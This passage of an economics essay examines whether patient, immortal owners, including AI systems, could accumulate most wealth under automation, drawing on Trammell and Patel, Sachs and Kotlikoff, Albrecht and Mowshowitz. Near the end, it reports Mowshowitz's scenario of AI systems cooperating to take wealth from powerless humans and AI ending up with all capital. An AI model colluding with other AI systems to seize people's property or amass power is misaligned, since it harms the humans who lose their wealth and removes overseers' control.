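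Obsolescence therefore limits the fortune that a system can build from its own work, but gives it no reason to spend the fortune later, because the system, unlike a retired person, has no last year to plan for.

An AI system is not necessarily patient. The 1% discount rate is an assumption, and a system trained to finish its users' tasks may have no reason to save at all. Pearson also imagines agents that want only enough computing power to keep reading Proust. They would need some money to keep running but would have no use for a large fortune.

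### What could still end the fortune

An AI system that owned property might go bankrupt, its developer might retire or delete it, or a government might seize its assets. Each possibility adds to the yearly risk that takes the place of the death rate.

Developers regularly withdraw older models from service as they release new ones, often within a few years, but they don't have to destroy them. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. The commitment doesn't require Anthropic to keep the models running. A stored model can't manage investments, though somebody could start it again. Developers who publish their weights can't delete the copies that other people have downloaded.

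If a fortune depended on a single model that stayed in service for four years on average, the risk of the model leaving service in any given year would be 25%, and no ordinary interest rate would allow the fortune to grow. A company or trust could avoid this by putting a newer model in charge of its money, but the newer model might be less patient. Andolfatto and Redekop found the same problem with human heirs, who don't necessarily inherit the patience that built the fortune.

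Copies protect an AI system against accidents. With three copies in different places, each with an independent 5% chance of destruction in any year, the chance of losing all three in the same year would be one in 8,000. But the owner could still lose the whole fortune to a court order, a bankruptcy or a stolen private key, even if every copy survived.

The risk that matters for accumulation is the risk of losing the property, and it might be no lower for an AI owner than for a company. Suppose it is 3% a year, the upper estimate for the failure rate of listed companies. An owner with a 1% discount rate that treats losing its property as the end of its plans would spend 4% of its wealth a year. With an interest rate of 5% and an economy growing at 2%, its share of wealth would shrink even if it never lost the property. It could lower the risk by spreading its wealth over many companies and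 countries, as a human owner can.

### New systems and copies

New AI systems would dilute old fortunes only if they kept what they earned and served some purpose other than an existing owner's. A developer that trains a new model normally collects the income from it, so the model adds to the developer's fortune. Adding copies of a system that share its goal doesn't dilute old fortunes either, however many copies there are, because their earnings serve the same purpose as the original's.

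Suppose instead that new AI systems owned themselves, that their number grew by 30% a year, and that their earnings made up 10% of national income, with the rest going to owners of capital. If all owners were equally patient, each existing fortune's share of wealth would fall by 3% a year and halve in 23 years. Even with such a small labour share, fortunes would be diluted much faster than they ever have been by human births.

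This depends on newcomers earning more than they cost to run. If anyone can copy a capable system, the copies will compete until the price of their work is close to the cost of the computing power they use. Pearson similarly argues that agents in general gain nothing from an advantage they all share, and that competition lowers the price of what they sell while raising the price of the computing power they need. Newcomers that earn only enough to cover their running costs cannot save, so they would not dilute anyone's share.

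A government could give every newcomer a grant to start saving with, but it would first have to decide what counts as one newcomer. If each copy of an AI system qualified, a rich owner could collect more grants by making more copies.

### Control over successors

Who was rich a thousand years ago has had little predictable effect on who is rich today, even though some people then were surely patient. Mortality alone does not fully explain this, because patient people could have left everything to heirs who shared their aims. One proposed explanation is that people were the most valuable resource in every past economy, and nobody can control what the next generation will want.

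It helps to group resources by the purpose they serve, such as enriching a family or supporting a religion, instead of by who owns them. The resources serving a purpose grow when its supporters invest, and shrink when some pass to people who want something else. In the past most income went to workers, who grew up with aims of their own. Patient supporters of a purpose could keep their land and tools devoted to it, but they had to win over new people every generation, including their own children.

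Machines could weaken this limit. Whoever builds a machine usually owns what it produces, and engineers may come to understand and shape AI systems far better than parents can shape children. If machines did nearly all the work, owners who devoted 1% of the world's resources to a purpose and reinvested everything might keep at least that share devoted to it for a very long time.

The argument is weakest in assuming control over AI systems, because developers cannot yet reliably give these systems the intended aims. If powerful systems ended up with other aims, those aims could persist instead. So the argument better supports the claim that some distribution of influence will last than the claim that today's distribution will.

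In a December 2025 essay, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly expect owners to put more effort into "commitment technology", meaning ways to bind their successors. Family trusts that pass on wealth without the right to spend it quickly are an early example. An AI system may be much easier to commit to a policy than a person is. Such a commitment would keep control from passing to less patient heirs or managers, which is how most old fortunes failed.

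An owner would need to take the right amount of risk as well as be patient. Suppose an investment gains 50% in half of all years and loses 40% in the others. It returns 5% a year on average, but a good year followed by a bad one leaves an owner who holds nothing else with 10% less. Over the same two years, an owner who puts a quarter of their wealth into it each year and holds the rest in cash gains about 0.6% a year. One quarter is the share given by the Kelly rule, which maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Trammell and Patel explain that, among owners who save equally and have the same investments open to them, those who roughly follow this rule almost certainly end up with nearly everything.

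### If the young have no wages to save

In the overlapping-generations models, the young use their wages to buy the capital stock from the old. Trammell and Patel argue that this mechanism fails under full automation. They define full automation as a state in which machines can produce every good and service, or a close substitute, and capital is abundant. People might still work and even earn high wages, but wages would be a negligible part of income. In the earlier example with a rising capital share, the share of capital that working cohorts can afford falls towards zero for the same reason.

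The wealth of each new cohort would then depend on how much their parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. A family that spent its fortune could never earn it back. Trammell and Patel argue that even if everyone saved the same fraction and earned the same return, the Gini coefficient for income would settle at a very high level. They suggest 0.95 as an illustration. The highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. If the richest also saved a larger fraction or earned higher returns, the coefficient would keep rising towards 1.

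They also expect interest rates many times higher than 5%, which would make the payout rule for foundations nearly meaningless. Foundations would get richer quickly but would still fall behind owners who earned the same return and spent less than 5% of their wealth a year.

Young people can become too poor to save long before their wages disappear. *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) presents a two-period model in which the young are unskilled and machines can do their work. The young invest half their wages in machines and in their own skills, then live on the income from both when they are old. Skilled workers and machines complement each other, so better machines make skills more valuable.

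Sachs and Kotlikoff then made each machine ten times as productive. Old people at the time gained enormously, because they already owned the machines and the skills. Young people's wages immediately fell by half, so they saved less. The next generation therefore started work with fewer machines and fewer skilled workers, and wages fell again.

| | Before | Long run after |
|---|---|---|
| Young worker's wage | 5.10 | 2.03 |
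| Savings of the young | 2.55 | 1.01 |
| Total output | 18.1 | 22.7 |
| What each pound saved returns in old age | £5.10 | £20.30 |
| Lifetime wellbeing (index) | 5.8 | 4.6 |

Every later generation is worse off than people were before the improvement, although the economy produces 25% more. Savers now earn four times as much on each pound, but they have too little to invest for this to make up for the lower wage.

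Nobody in the model lives forever, so nobody can take full advantage of the higher return. If a generation lasts 30 years, the return has risen from about 5.4% to 10% a year. Under the model's formulas, it stays at 10% however much savers invest, as long as they divide the money sensibly between machines and skills. An immortal saver with a 1% discount rate that could finance both machines and skills would multiply its wealth by 15 every generation, while the savings of the young stayed the same. If it started with 1% of what the young save, it would have 34 times what they save after 90 years.

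The result depends on machines competing mainly with the young, and Sachs and Kotlikoff chose the numbers to illustrate what could happen, not to match a real economy. They also show how a government could avoid it. In their example, the government takes about a fifth of the machines from the old when the improvement arrives, keeps that stock, and pays the income from it to each new generation of young people. The payments give the young something to save from, as wages used to, and everyone ends up better off than before the improvement.

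### The return this would take

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that wages would shrink to a negligible share of income. That would happen only if machines were perfect substitutes for people, leaving no task at which people have even a relative advantage, or if capital grew without limit and wages did not keep up.

The second requires capital to keep earning enough to cover wear and obsolescence, plus the return savers demand for waiting. Albrecht thinks AI hardware could plausibly lose 30% of its value a year, mainly because better hardware keeps appearing. If savers demand another 3%, each new machine must add output worth at least 33% of its cost every year, however many machines already exist. A shortage of land or energy could make that impossible. Faster progress makes it easier for machines to replace people, but also makes existing machines obsolete sooner.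 Albrecht therefore thinks capital's share of income could level off at 70% or 80%.

This is a good argument against assuming that the labour share goes to zero, but a much weaker one against patient owners accumulating most of the capital. In the earlier two-period example, a saver who never dies already ends up with 87% of the capital when the capital share is 70%. In Albrecht's model, too, accumulation stops only when the return, after wear and obsolescence, has fallen to the rate that savers demand. If savers differ in patience and some never die, the most patient keep accumulating after everyone else has stopped, as in the Ramsey outcome. For an owner with a 1% discount rate, the hurdle is 31% instead of 33%.

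### Whether the property would last

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital* (2026), accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but thinks the premises describe an absurd world. In that world, machines can do everything better than people, yet people still own the machines and courts still enforce property claims of any size, even to whole galaxies. The technology analyst Ben Thompson, whom Mowshowitz quotes, also finds it odd that such capable AI would remain under human control and obey the property laws of 2025. If it did, and brought abundance, Thompson would expect ideas about property to change considerably.

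Mowshowitz argues that AI systems would find it hard to trade if they could not own property, and that the existing system of property might stop working. If they could own property, he thinks they would eventually hold all the capital, even if everyone respected human claims, because the best investors would be AI systems. If people still had substantial wealth but no power, AI systems might cooperate to take it while still respecting one another's property. Mowshowitz notes that wealthy groups without power have often lost their property this way.

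People could also lose their share of wealth without confiscation. In a comment on Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that rapid change keeps creating new forms of capital, and that AI systems will know more than people about which of them are valuable. Human owners could not protect themselves by buying a little of everything, because much of it would not be for sale to them. If people spent the same fraction of their wealth as AI owners but earned two percentage points a year less on it, their wealth relative to that of AI owners would fall by 86% in a century.

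Insecure property weakens predictions about who will own everything more than it weakens the prediction that ownership will be concentrated, because someone can seize a fortune without breaking it up. Henry VIII sold much of the land he took from the monasteries because he needed money, but a government or an AI system that didn't need money could keep what it took.

The risk of seizure weakens the case for saving patiently, because an owner who expects to lose a fortune within decades has less reason to build one. This applies to AI systems as much as to people.

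### Taxes that do not wait for a death

Trammell and Patel would limit inequality with steep taxes on large holdings of capital, especially large inheritances. Most people value a pound left to their heirs less than a pound they spend later themselves, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than taxing the living does. Mowshowitz objects that in such a future neither rich people nor AI systems need ever die, so an inheritance tax would never fall due, just as feudal inheritance payments never fell due on land held by an English abbey.

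A yearly wealth tax can be collected from owners who never die, but it has to be progressive to change who owns what. If everyone pays 3%, the wealth of a saver with a 1% discount rate still grows 3 percentage points a year faster than that of a saver with a 4% rate. If only the largest fortunes pay the 3%, the patient saver loses this advantage once its fortune is large enough to be taxed. Such a tax would be hard to collect unless countries cooperated, because factories that need no workers can move almost anywhere. Albrecht adds that as long as wages still matter, the tax would lower them, as in the earlier two-period example.

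Trammell and Patel also consider extending the rule for foundations to individuals, requiring them to spend a minimum fraction of their wealth. This would limit the wealth of patient savers, as ageing does, but someone would have to define spending. Trammell and Patel expect some owners to "spend" on things that are close to investment, such as research, and Mowshowitz fears that others would waste enormous resources just to comply.

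### People who live much longer

Medicine could also weaken the limits on human savers without removing them. In the life-cycle example with a 40-year career and a 20-year retirement, the saver with a 1% discount rate retires with 2.2 times as much wealth as the one with a 4% rate. If the career and the retirement were both three times as long, the ratio would be about 22. The saver with the 4% rate would set aside less than 1% of the value of lifetime wages for a retirement 120 years away.

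Even so, the ratio would not grow from one generation to the next, because both would still spend their savings before they died.

Life expectancy could grow much further if people stopped ageing and died only from accidents and other causes unrelated to age. At a death rate of 0.1% a year, expected remaining life is 1,000 years. In the perpetual-youth model with this death rate, a patient half of the population eventually holds 99% of total wealth. The 99% figure assumes that births are as rare as deaths. If people kept having children at 1% of the population a year without leaving them money, dilution would be much faster.

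Long lives would also delay inheritance. If parents have children at 30 and die at 90, their children inherit at 60. If everyone lives to 150 and still has children at 30, the children inherit at 120. Trammell and Patel point out that without wages, people might be poor for most of their lives and then orders of magnitude richer in their last two or three decades. They think parents may respond by giving their children much more of their wealth before they die.
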